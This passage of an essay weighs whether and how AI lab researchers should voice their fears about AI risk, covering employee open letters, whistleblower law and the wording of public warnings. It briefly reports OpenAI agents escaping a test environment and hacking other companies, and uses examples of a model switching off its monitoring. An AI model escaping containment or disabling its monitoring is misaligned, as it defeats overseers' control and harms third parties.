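A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind who joined the discussion had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. At OpenAI, this person had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when they hardly cared about keeping the job. They concluded that few people in such places act on their own beliefs, because almost everyone is watching what everyone else seems to think. If so, quiet influence might even strengthen the taboo against honest talk. An Anthropic employee reported the opposite experience: they thought a worldwide halt to AI progress for a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and regularly said such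 things inside the company with little social penalty. Researchers therefore need to find out how their own company treats frankness before they assume that it would ruin them.

They should also be wary of arguments for discretion that suit their employer. Ngo was working at OpenAI when he wrote about the risks of public advocacy in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. One reader objected that his conflict of interest needed mentioning, and another replied that one could tell an equally persuasive story about the risks of saying too little.

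### Whether one more voice matters

Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees publicly asked for everyone to stop. Ten months later, in July 2026, employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that well over 4 percent of the biggest names signed.

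The statement shows that many employees will sign a moderate request. It doesn't prove Nanda wrong, because its signatories wanted the ability to slow down and didn't ask anyone to stop.

It is harder to tell whether the signatures changed anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns. But a week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this incident forced the company to pause training. The incident may also have persuaded many employees to sign.

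Commenters on the essay had a similar argument about why politicians in Washington began to take AI risk seriously in 2023. One credited ChatGPT, arguing that people respond more to visible evidence than to a few brave speakers, but said that year's extinction statement may also have helped by showing policymakers how many experts were worried.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why the effect of a single voice is hard to predict in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One will riot alone, another will join after one person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only one person riots. If AI researchers behave like this, most public statements will achieve nothing, as Nanda expects, but an occasional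 one will prompt hundreds more, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be.

An organizer could reduce the problem by collecting signatures in confidence and publishing them only after, say, 200 people have signed. No signatory would then risk speaking out alone, and the statement would have too many names for policymakers to miss.

### Whether silence misleads

Nanda conceded that viewers of a recent podcast interview with him might draw some wrong conclusions if they thought he was fully speaking his mind. He regarded this as a real downside, but one worth accepting. He also thought audiences should always assume that a large company's employees hold something back.

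Whether that assumption protects the audience depends on what people know. Suppose half of a company's safety researchers are alarmed. The researchers who aren't alarmed sound cheerful in 90 percent of their interviews, while the alarmed ones sound cheerful in 80 percent of theirs because company rules restrain them. A listener who knows all this should still see a 47 percent chance that a cheerful speaker is alarmed. A listener who thinks alarmed researchers would sound cheerful only 20 percent of the time would put the chance at 18 percent. In this invented example, the interview badly misleads the second listener, even though every sentence in it may be true.

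Most listeners probably resemble the second one, since few outsiders know how closely companies control what researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right.

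Soares therefore has the stronger argument here, at least about interviews. A safety researcher's public silence may mislead some people, but cheerful interviews from one who privately believes that the industry is gambling with everyone's lives will mislead many more. Nanda said that media work was only a small part of his impact. If so, a researcher in his position could turn down any interview that would leave a false impression and lose little impact. A researcher could also say on air that the company restricts what they can discuss, which would put the audience in the first listener's position.

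### Saying less than the essay asks

Some employees sought a more modest public statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beneath the essay that it seemed really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Nanda thought this was obviously reasonable but much weaker than a call for a ban, because someone who expects researchers to solve the problem in time could agree with it. Another reader thought Gao's statement clearly implied that companies should not be racing now.

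One commenter wanted experts to state the danger plainly without saying that governments should pause AI. Someone replied that a person who warns of catastrophic risk might also mean "give me more money", "put me in charge" or "help us beat our careless rivals", and that some politicians who hear about the danger ask whether the experts support stopping.

Researchers do not need to know about diplomacy to know whether they would welcome an agreement that bound every company, including their own. Those who would welcome one can say so and leave arms control specialists to judge whether it is feasible.

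Others would wait to call for a pause. One signatory of the 2023 open letter calling for one later came to think the letter was premature. The signatory expected that in a few years there would be more solid evidence that AI systems misbehave, and that AI could do much of the safety research during a pause, and worried that early calls might use up political will. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay on pausing AI, suggested that a campaign might win only a partial pause, which applied in some countries or restricted large training runs but not better algorithms. If governments then lifted it because the campaigners seemed to have raised a false alarm, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

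These are good reasons for campaigners to choose their moment carefully, but they don't show that employees should hide what they prefer. One of the essay's authors replied that experts can say an agreement would be better than the race without deciding when it should begin. The escape of OpenAI's agents is also the kind of evidence the signatory was waiting for, so the case for delay is weaker than it was in 2025.

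Several commenters objected to withholding respect from employees who stay silent. One predicted that if speaking out became the norm, people would be pressured to make statements more extreme than their real views. Another called the proposal a threat. One author replied that they had never wanted anyone to say something they didn't believe. Even so, social pressure would defeat part of the authors' purpose. They value public statements partly because an employee has to give something up to make one, which shows sincerity. If employees lose friends by staying silent, a statement is no longer good evidence of what they think.

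### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023, at 75, that he was leaving Google after ten years there. He told *The New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He then clarified that he had not left to attack Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

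Hinton felt that his job at Google restricted him, even though he was one of the most famous scientists in the field and the company could hardly have silenced him. This supports Soares's suspicion that insiders tell the public less than they believe. But Hinton's example is a poor guide to what most researchers could achieve by leaving, because he was near the end of his career and sure of worldwide attention. A 28-year-old researcher would give up decades of possible influence and might get no attention, although the September 2026 resignation also reached a mass audience.

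### The "Right to Warn" letter

Other employees have had to choose between money and the freedom to speak publicly. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

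In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

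1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested shares because of such criticism.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
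4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle resembles De George's requirement that employees try internal channels first. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but wanted them free to go public until then.

Nanda also signed this letter. He could consistently defend his colleagues' freedom to speak in 2024 and decline to call for a ban in 2025, because a person can have a right and still think it unwise to use it.

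The letter covers opinions as well as disclosures. An employee who says the whole industry is reckless is raising a concern about risk even if nobody has broken a law. But the principles bind only companies that adopt them. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, and Anthropic said that July that it would not use its past agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Neither step prevents a manager from excluding an outspoken employee from important meetings.

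### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report violations of the law. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, it gave the signatories of the letter little protection because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Employees can also report violations of the act itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skips a check it promised to make may have broken the law. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes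 the legislation in all three states as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The California act has two large gaps. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the act protects. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices the same problem may not. The act also doesn't protect reports to the press or the public, only those to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

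| What the safety researcher says | To whom | Does the California act protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A model switched off its monitoring, and managers plan to release it anyway | Attorney general | Yes, if they reasonably believe this poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe |
| The company skipped a check that its published framework requires | Attorney general | Yes |
| Either of the above | A newspaper | No |
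| There is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill most people within ten years | A newspaper | No |
| Governments should ban the training of more capable systems | A newspaper | No |

Even a forecast sent to the attorney general would probably fall outside the act, because it describes a danger from the whole industry and not a specific danger from one company's activities. When an employee reports a fact, a court can read the framework, examine the test records and decide whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern. It has no comparable way to decide whether a belief in a 10 percent chance of extinction is reasonable. A law that protected every pessimistic opinion about an employer's industry would also make it hard for companies to choose who speaks for them.

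Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities or "AI violations", including a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. This too fits a test result better than a forecast. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups backed the bill, and its sponsor argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from going to the government. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

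British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects some disclosures about dangers to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal took that word, in the same statute, to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent doesn't believe it is likely in that sense. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They let employees go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report.

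Calling for a ban may have more legal protection in California than making a forecast. State labor law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and the state's Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include supporting a cause. It is unclear how far this would protect a safety researcher whose cause is shutting down the employer's main business.

Legal protection can also be hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who watched it happen may have decided to keep quiet.

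### What the company researcher should do

The company researcher from the first section should handle their two kinds of knowledge separately. If the researcher learns that managers plan to release a model that switches off its monitoring, the California act protects them when they object inside the company and when they then go to the attorney general. They should get advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for the company before giving documents to anyone else. If they went to a newspaper first, they would lose most of this protection, and its readers can't order the company to do anything.

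The researcher can, by contrast, explain their 10 percent estimate using published evidence, without revealing secrets or needing a whistleblower law. The main risk is that managers will trust them less. That risk is probably small at a company where senior staff already give similar figures publicly, and there the researcher should state the estimate when asked and make clear that it is a personal view. At a company that punishes such remarks, they could join a confidential collection of signatures. They should refuse any interview that would require them to sound more confident than they are.

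Suppose the researcher would also prefer a ban. Nanda's doubts that governments would adopt one are a good reason for the researcher to work on something other than campaigning for it. But the researcher shouldn't let a legislator believe that they are content with the race. If asked whether they would support an agreement that stopped every company, they should say yes.

A researcher who stays publicly silent to keep influence inside the company should check whether they have any. They could list the changes they expect to bring about within a year, such as getting outside testers access to a model before its release, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in the industry. If none of these changes has happened by then, the researcher should wait another year only if they have a reason that would convince the friend.

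## How should the warning be worded?

Researchers who speak publicly usually get much less time than the subject needs. A television interview may allow only three sentences, so the researcher has to leave out some of the danger or some of the doubt. Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of this problem, and critics quoted it against him for decades.

### The double ethical bind

Schneider described the bind in an interview in the October 1989 issue of *Discover*, an American science magazine. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had promised to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they wanted to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He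 thought no formula could solve the problem and each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant "being both".

People who wanted to discredit Schneider almost always left out that last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind." Without them, he seems to admit that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions a Detroit editorial that attacked him, and argues that the full passage criticizes the sound-bite system.

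The economist Julian Simon, who thought that human welfare was improving in nearly every respect, went further. In the March 1996 issue of *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newspaper, he wrongly quoted Schneider as saying that "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" to get publicity for their cause. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print, and the newspaper gave Schneider space to reply.

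In that reply, Schneider printed the whole passage and complained that even Simon's corrected version took his words out of context. He explained that he had been objecting to sound bites, because nobody gets enough media time to cover all the caveats (which he had called being honest) or all the plausible threats (which he had called being effective).

The physicist Paul Roman was not satisfied. In a letter to the newspaper, *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, he wrote that Simon's sentence was a crude overstatement but captured what Schneider thought, since Schneider's actual words also have scientists making little mention of their doubts. Roman pointed out that the newspaper had printed the society's guidelines for professional conduct on the page before Schneider's reply, and asked whether the two were compatible.

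Simon's version was false, and the critics who cut the last sentence misrepresented Schneider. But Roman was right that the original wording is a poor guide to conduct. "We have to" could describe what the media demand or tell scientists what to do, and a "balance" between effectiveness and honesty suggests giving up some of each. Schneider's later explanation is easier to defend because it treats the problem as a shortage of time. Anyone who speaks for thirty seconds leaves out most of what they know, but this matters only if the missing part would have changed the listener's view of the danger.

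### Ways out of the bind

One part of Schneider's own solution was to use metaphors that "convey both urgency and uncertainty", and he often used one about dice. Greenhouse gases load the dice, so hot summers come up more often, but one hot summer doesn't prove the dice are loaded. Only a long series of rolls would show that. A speaker can explain this in a few seconds, and listeners learn both that the danger is growing and that a single event is weak evidence of it.

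Dice are less helpful for describing an AI catastrophe, because nobody will observe a series of such catastrophes. A researcher could instead compare the situation to boarding an aircraft that has a one in ten chance of crashing. This conveys both the size of the risk and that the aircraft will probably land. But it wrongly suggests that someone has calculated the odds from past crashes, so the researcher should add that nobody knows the true figure.

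Schneider also recommended backing the short account with longer ones. A viewer who wanted to know more could read an editorial by the same scientist, then an article, then a book, each covering the risks and caveats in more detail. The professor could easily do this with a web page that gives the 10 percent estimate, the reasons for it and the main objections. But most viewers will never open the page, so having one doesn't excuse a misleading short version.

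Simon Donner, the climate scientist who doubted that anyone could be an honest broker in 700 words, offers a different way to think about the bind. He puts science at one end of a continuum and advocacy at the other, with many possible positions between them, and advises scientists to use research and self-criticism to decide where they belong. An AI researcher might move along it as follows:

1. "This model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 100 tests."
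2. "I think there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years."
3. "That risk is too high."
4. "Governments should slow AI development down."
5. "Parliament should pass this bill."

Each statement depends more on the speaker's values and political judgment than the one before it. The continuum is useful because it shows researchers the options between silence and a campaign. The professor could stop at the third statement, for example. But it doesn't measure honesty. Someone who reports the 12 failures and hides a later version's perfect score is being dishonest, even though the claim falls at the scientific end. It is also possible to campaign for the bill, at the other end, and be honest about its faults. Donner's continuum helps researchers decide what kind of claim to make, but not how much doubt to express about it.

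Judith Curry rejects the idea of a balance. In *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (2011), she argued that scientists face the bind only when they try to influence the public and policy, not when they simply discuss their latest findings with a reporter. Curry headed the School of Earth and Atmospheric Sciences at the Georgia Institute of Technology and infuriated many colleagues by engaging with climate skeptics, according to Scientific American's *Climate Heretic*.

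In a later post, Curry endorsed an essay by Peter Lee, who teaches ethics at the University of Portsmouth. Lee wrote it for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy. He argued that scientists can't trade honesty for effectiveness, because people who discover the dishonesty stop trusting them, and they then lose their effectiveness too. He called leaving out doubts "a subtle deception" and thought that someone who did the same when testing a new medicine would lose their job.

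Scientists could not give interviews if they always had to state every doubt, as Lee may have meant. Curry herself fully agreed with Schneider's advice to produce accounts at several levels of detail, which makes sense only if the shortest may leave things out. A more reasonable rule is that researchers may omit minor doubts but not one that would change the listener's conclusion. Under this rule, a researcher who gives a 10 percent estimate must also mention that experienced forecasters put the risk far lower, because that would clearly change the listener's conclusion.

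### When scientists say too little

Schneider's critics assumed that scientists who want attention will exaggerate. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2007) worried that scientists were understating the danger. A lawyer for car manufacturers, who were suing California's air regulator, had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't immediately think of one, although his conversations and emails with glaciologists had given him the impression that they were deeply concerned.

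Hansen suspected what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. It wasn't obvious who was right, but Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Hansen also believed that caution helped scientists get funding. The US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

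Hansen admitted that these were subjective impressions and that he couldn't prove reticence existed, but he had one good piece of testimony. After he told Congress in the late 1980s that greenhouse warming had begun, scientists at a conference told a reporter that most of them would probably agree in a secret ballot. They were bothered that he was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

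In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined the record of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and described a pattern of understatement that they called "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. Summer ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the models had predicted. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

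The 2013 paper "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" suggests that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so a dramatic result feels unscientific to them, and they also fear being called alarmist. Political pressure can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry had a stake in the answer.

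The study's most instructive case is the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC knew it couldn't trust the available models to predict how quickly ice would flow into the sea, because parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models could explain. It published a projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100 and explained that this left out rapid changes in ice flow, but it didn't estimate how much those changes might add. It could instead have presented its total as a probable minimum. Hansen complained that after the report came out, the media said scientists expected a smaller rise than before. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimeters for very high emissions, and said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 meters.

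Assessors should state a total and its largest omission in the same sentence. If they can estimate the harm from AI-related cyberattacks and biological weapons but not from losing control of AI, their summary should describe the total as a minimum. Brysse and colleagues thought that caution might affect groups writing assessments more than individual scientists.

Brysse and colleagues' evidence that scientists usually understate danger is weaker. The IPCC's temperature projections were about right, and its 1990 report predicted too much sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they had examined only a small part of all climate projections, and that the climate may start changing faster than forecasters can keep up with. In *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), Roger Pielke counted 11 cases in their study. By his tally, scientists had been accurate in five, had predicted too little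 in five and too much in one. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, at least five of six would still be underestimates about 11 percent of the time. Pielke also noted that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, so a handful of cases can't show whether the report as a whole predicted too little or too much.

### When scientists say too much

The same 2007 assessment also contained the IPCC's most embarrassing exaggeration, a claim that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article based on one scientist's unpublished estimate. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for the error. Pielke quotes Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, who was worried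 that the mistakes found in the report all seemed to make climate change look more serious.

The same assessment therefore understated sea level rise and overstated glacier melt. Readers who doubled every figure because they had learned that scientists are too cautious would have been even more wrong about the Himalayas. Researchers shouldn't make this adjustment for their audience either. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks AI experts understate the danger should still report 10 percent and explain why they think the experts understate it.

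Hansen's own arithmetic shows how someone who criticizes excessive caution can go too far. As an illustration, he supposed that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 1 centimeter between 2005 and 2015 and that this contribution would double every decade, for a total of about 5 meters by 2095. He said he couldn't prove that the doubling time was ten years, but was confident that his estimate was far better than one based on a constant rate. Satellite measurements up to 2020 put the contribution at about 1 millimeter a year, so the first doubling was not yet visible. Like Carl Sagan on nuclear winter, Hansen had identified a real danger and attached a stark number to it. Readers can discount the 5 meters because he said he couldn't prove the doubling time, but only if whoever repeats the figure also repeats that caveat.

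A careful warning can also look like an exaggeration afterwards. In February 1992 NASA scientists announced that they had found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and that a hole in the ozone layer could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds that speed up ozone destruction didn't form, and no hole opened. According to Brysse and colleagues, the science behind the warning was sound. But a *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold period, a hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open over the Arctic.

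This case counts against Curry's view that scientists avoid the dilemma when they only report findings. NASA was reporting a recent measurement, and still had to decide how much to say about its possible consequences. The scientists could have protected themselves better by stating the condition in the first sentence: "If the Arctic stays cold until spring, an ozone hole could open." Anyone could then have seen in April why no hole had opened.

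### Blunt or measured language about AI

AI researchers face some pressure to exaggerate, since reporters like a dramatic quote. But many feel more pressure to sound moderate, because human extinction sounds like science fiction to many officials and employers dislike frightening headlines. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic soften their words when they talk to the press.

Some people in the field consider this softening dishonest. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour criticized people who privately wanted to stop the race to superhuman AI but publicly supported milder measures to seem reasonable. Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks researchers should say what they believe as if it were sensible, because listeners notice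 embarrassment and conclude that the speaker doesn't take the danger seriously.

"Lying" is too strong a word for most of the conduct Leahy and Alfour describe. A researcher who wants a halt and publicly supports safety testing has said nothing false, unless they add that testing would be enough. But Leahy and Alfour are right about the combined effect. Suppose 100 researchers would like a halt, but each asks a minister only for more testing because a halt sounds extreme. The minister will reasonably conclude that 100 experts consider more testing an adequate response. Each researcher may then cite the minister's lack of interest in a halt as a reason not to mention it.

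Buck Shlegeris defends a more moderate approach. He leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he says he spends most of his time on fairly cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt. He thinks this work improves his own judgment, because company staff know the subject well and quickly notice weak arguments. People who campaign for radical change mostly address officials and the public, who know little about AI. These campaigners have to compete for attention and sound confident, and their audiences seldom correct them.

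Shlegeris doesn't claim this proves moderates have the right strategy. He also thinks working inside an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgment, and he works outside one himself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied that the desire to seem moderate distorts people's beliefs. He cited a forecast that had put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of six steps on the way to disaster. If a forecaster lowers each probability slightly to sound moderate, the reductions compound. Six steps at 90 percent each give a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, but six at 70 percent give only 12 percent. Exaggerating every step causes the opposite error. This doesn't show that Carlsmith lowered his probabilities, but it is a reason to check each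 one.

Other participants objected when critics called the old forecasts obviously wrong. One pointed out that people easily convince themselves afterwards that they had known the answer, and that only predictions stated in advance deserve credit. This is a reason for everyone in the dispute to speak plainly, since a vague public statement can't later be judged right or wrong.

Another commenter observed that people can be moderate in their beliefs or in their strategies. Yudkowsky was mainly attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. Neither position determines how to word a warning. An engineer can work on an inexpensive monitoring tool and still tell a legislator that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Shlegeris's argument is a good reason to test a warning on knowledgeable skeptics before broadcasting it, but not to make it vaguer.

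Researchers who admire blunt speakers should be careful about borrowing their words. Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone, so for them "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a frank statement of belief. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would exaggerate by repeating it.

Those who favor measured language also warn that blunt statements may provoke a backlash or turn AI safety into a partisan cause. They would rather appear normal and build relationships with officials over several years. This approach is sensible if the problem is not urgent, but it suits people who expect a catastrophe within ten years less well. Even so, they also need officials to remain willing to talk to them.

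Restraint about unrelated political disputes is easier to defend. Some campaigners for a worldwide ban on superhuman AI advise experts never to post about them. An AI researcher who attacks one party's immigration policy probably won't change anyone's mind about immigration, but will give that party's supporters a reason to ignore the warning about AI. Staying silent about immigration doesn't withhold anything listeners need to judge the danger from AI.

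Researchers should, however, disclose political views that affect their advice. A researcher who wants governments to take over AI development partly out of distrust for all large companies should say so. Listeners will often guess such views anyway and trust the researcher less for hiding them. Schmidt's advice to be explicit about one's values applies here.

### Whether a true statement can deceive

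Suppose a homeowner tells a buyer, "The roof didn't leak last month," knowing that it leaks whenever it rains and that last month was dry. The sentence is true, so the owner hasn't lied by the usual definition. But the buyer assumes that the owner mentioned last month because it was typical, and the owner relies on that. Most people would call this deception. A researcher who believes catastrophe is likely but says "AI has risks, like any technology" is doing something similar if they know that listeners will think of risks like car accidents and prefer that they do.

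Intention matters, since an inexperienced speaker can mislead people by accident. But once researchers learn that audiences regularly misunderstand a phrase, they can't keep using it and blame the audience.

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John challenges the assumption behind this criticism, arguing that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Most people can't check what scientists tell them, and many have a false picture of how research works. If they see scientists guessing, quarreling and discarding data, they may stop trusting well-supported conclusions. John thinks openness can therefore leave the public with fewer true beliefs. He thinks our concern should be whether people can learn reliably from scientific institutions, and that individual virtues such as sincerity don't always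 help with that.

Alfred Moore (2018) recalls a survey published in 1961 in which about 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Moore thinks experts' frequent distrust of the public is at least as important as the common complaint that the public distrusts experts. An AI researcher who softens a warning because the public might panic should ask whether they have better evidence than those doctors did. Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, describing it as permitting experts to lie to preserve trust.

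John's worry about trust has some support. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness increases people's trust in science when the news is good and reduces it when the news is bad. If so, Lee was too confident that dishonesty always defeats itself. Rather than recommend lying, though, the article proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that they no longer take every admitted error as a scandal. Researchers who state their doubts about AI in every interview help teach this.

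John's argument works best for official assessments. When the assessor signs a chapter, readers want to know what the panel could support, and they would learn less if every contributor inserted a personal estimate. The assessor can therefore sign a text that expresses less concern than the assessor feels, as long as it describes the evidence fairly and readers know it is a joint statement.

The argument works badly for a personal estimate of the risk. When a reporter asks the professor, "How worried are you?", the answer is useful only if it is sincere. Listeners have to rely on that sincerity because no institution has established the 10 percent figure by a standard they could rely on instead. If the professor says 1 percent to avoid frightening people, or 30 percent to wake them up, the reporter does not learn what the professor thinks.

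### One credence in three wordings

Suppose the professor has half a minute on the evening news. They believe there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill most people within ten years. An alarming way to put it would be:

"AI could kill everyone you love within ten years, and the people building it don't know how to control it."

The professor believes every word of this. But "could" covers everything from one in a million to near certainty, so viewers will judge the probability from the professor's tone and from the words "everyone you love". A typical viewer would probably infer that catastrophe is more likely than not, and that experts agree. The viewer might despair, or might decide ten years later that the professor had been wrong.

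A muffled version would be:

"Like any powerful technology, AI brings risks as well as benefits, and we need to keep investing in safety research."

The professor believes all of this too. The viewer would probably think of risks like those of cars or new medicines, put the chance of mass death close to zero, and assume the safety research is going well. If the viewer later learned that the professor put that chance at 10 percent, they would have reason to feel deceived.

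Viewers can't learn from either the alarming or the muffled version how likely the professor thinks catastrophe is. Someone who put the chance at 0.1 percent could sincerely say either one, and so could someone who put it at 90 percent.

A plain and complete version would be:

"I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI will kill most people within ten years. It probably won't happen, but I think that risk is far too high. This is my judgment, and nobody can measure the probability. Some of my colleagues put it higher, and many good forecasters put it below 1 percent. I'm worried because companies are building increasingly capable systems without knowing how to control them."

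This takes about thirty seconds to say. The viewer can learn from it that an informed person sees a serious danger but still expects to be safe, and that other informed people disagree. The viewer also gets a reason for the concern, which they can look into. Some will still hear only "kill most people", and others only "probably won't happen", but the professor has given both groups what they need to correct that impression.

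Research on how people read probability words supports stating the probability as a number. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports that contained phrases such as "very likely", which the IPCC uses for a chance above 90 percent. The volunteers took these phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. The experiment didn't test warnings of extinction, which may frighten people enough that they ignore any number.

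An editor may cut the professor's thirty seconds to five, so the professor should put the probability in the same sentence as the deaths. Then, if only that sentence is kept, it is still accurate. Putting the probability last is riskier, because an editor can cut "AI will kill most people, in my view, with a probability I'd put at one in ten" after the first five words.

In a television discussion shortly before his death in 2010, which Curry quotes, Schneider said, "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system." He added that this was a personal view based on his values, and that he always said so. He also complained that reporters turned such concern into a belief that the worst case was certain, and misrepresented colleagues who thought a mild outcome more likely in the same way.

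An audience member asked why he had never heard climate scientists publicly correct politicians and environmentalists who exaggerated. Schneider answered that he had been doing so for 40 years. AI researchers should do the same when a newspaper reports a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as a certainty, even if the exaggeration helps their cause. People have more reason to believe a researcher who says an official reassurance is false if they have seen that researcher correct an exaggeration.

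The company researcher should add a sentence disclosing their shares and saying that they can't discuss some of what they know. An assessor who is asked about the assessment should report its findings and say that it gives no overall probability. They shouldn't give their own figure in a way that makes it sound like the panel's.
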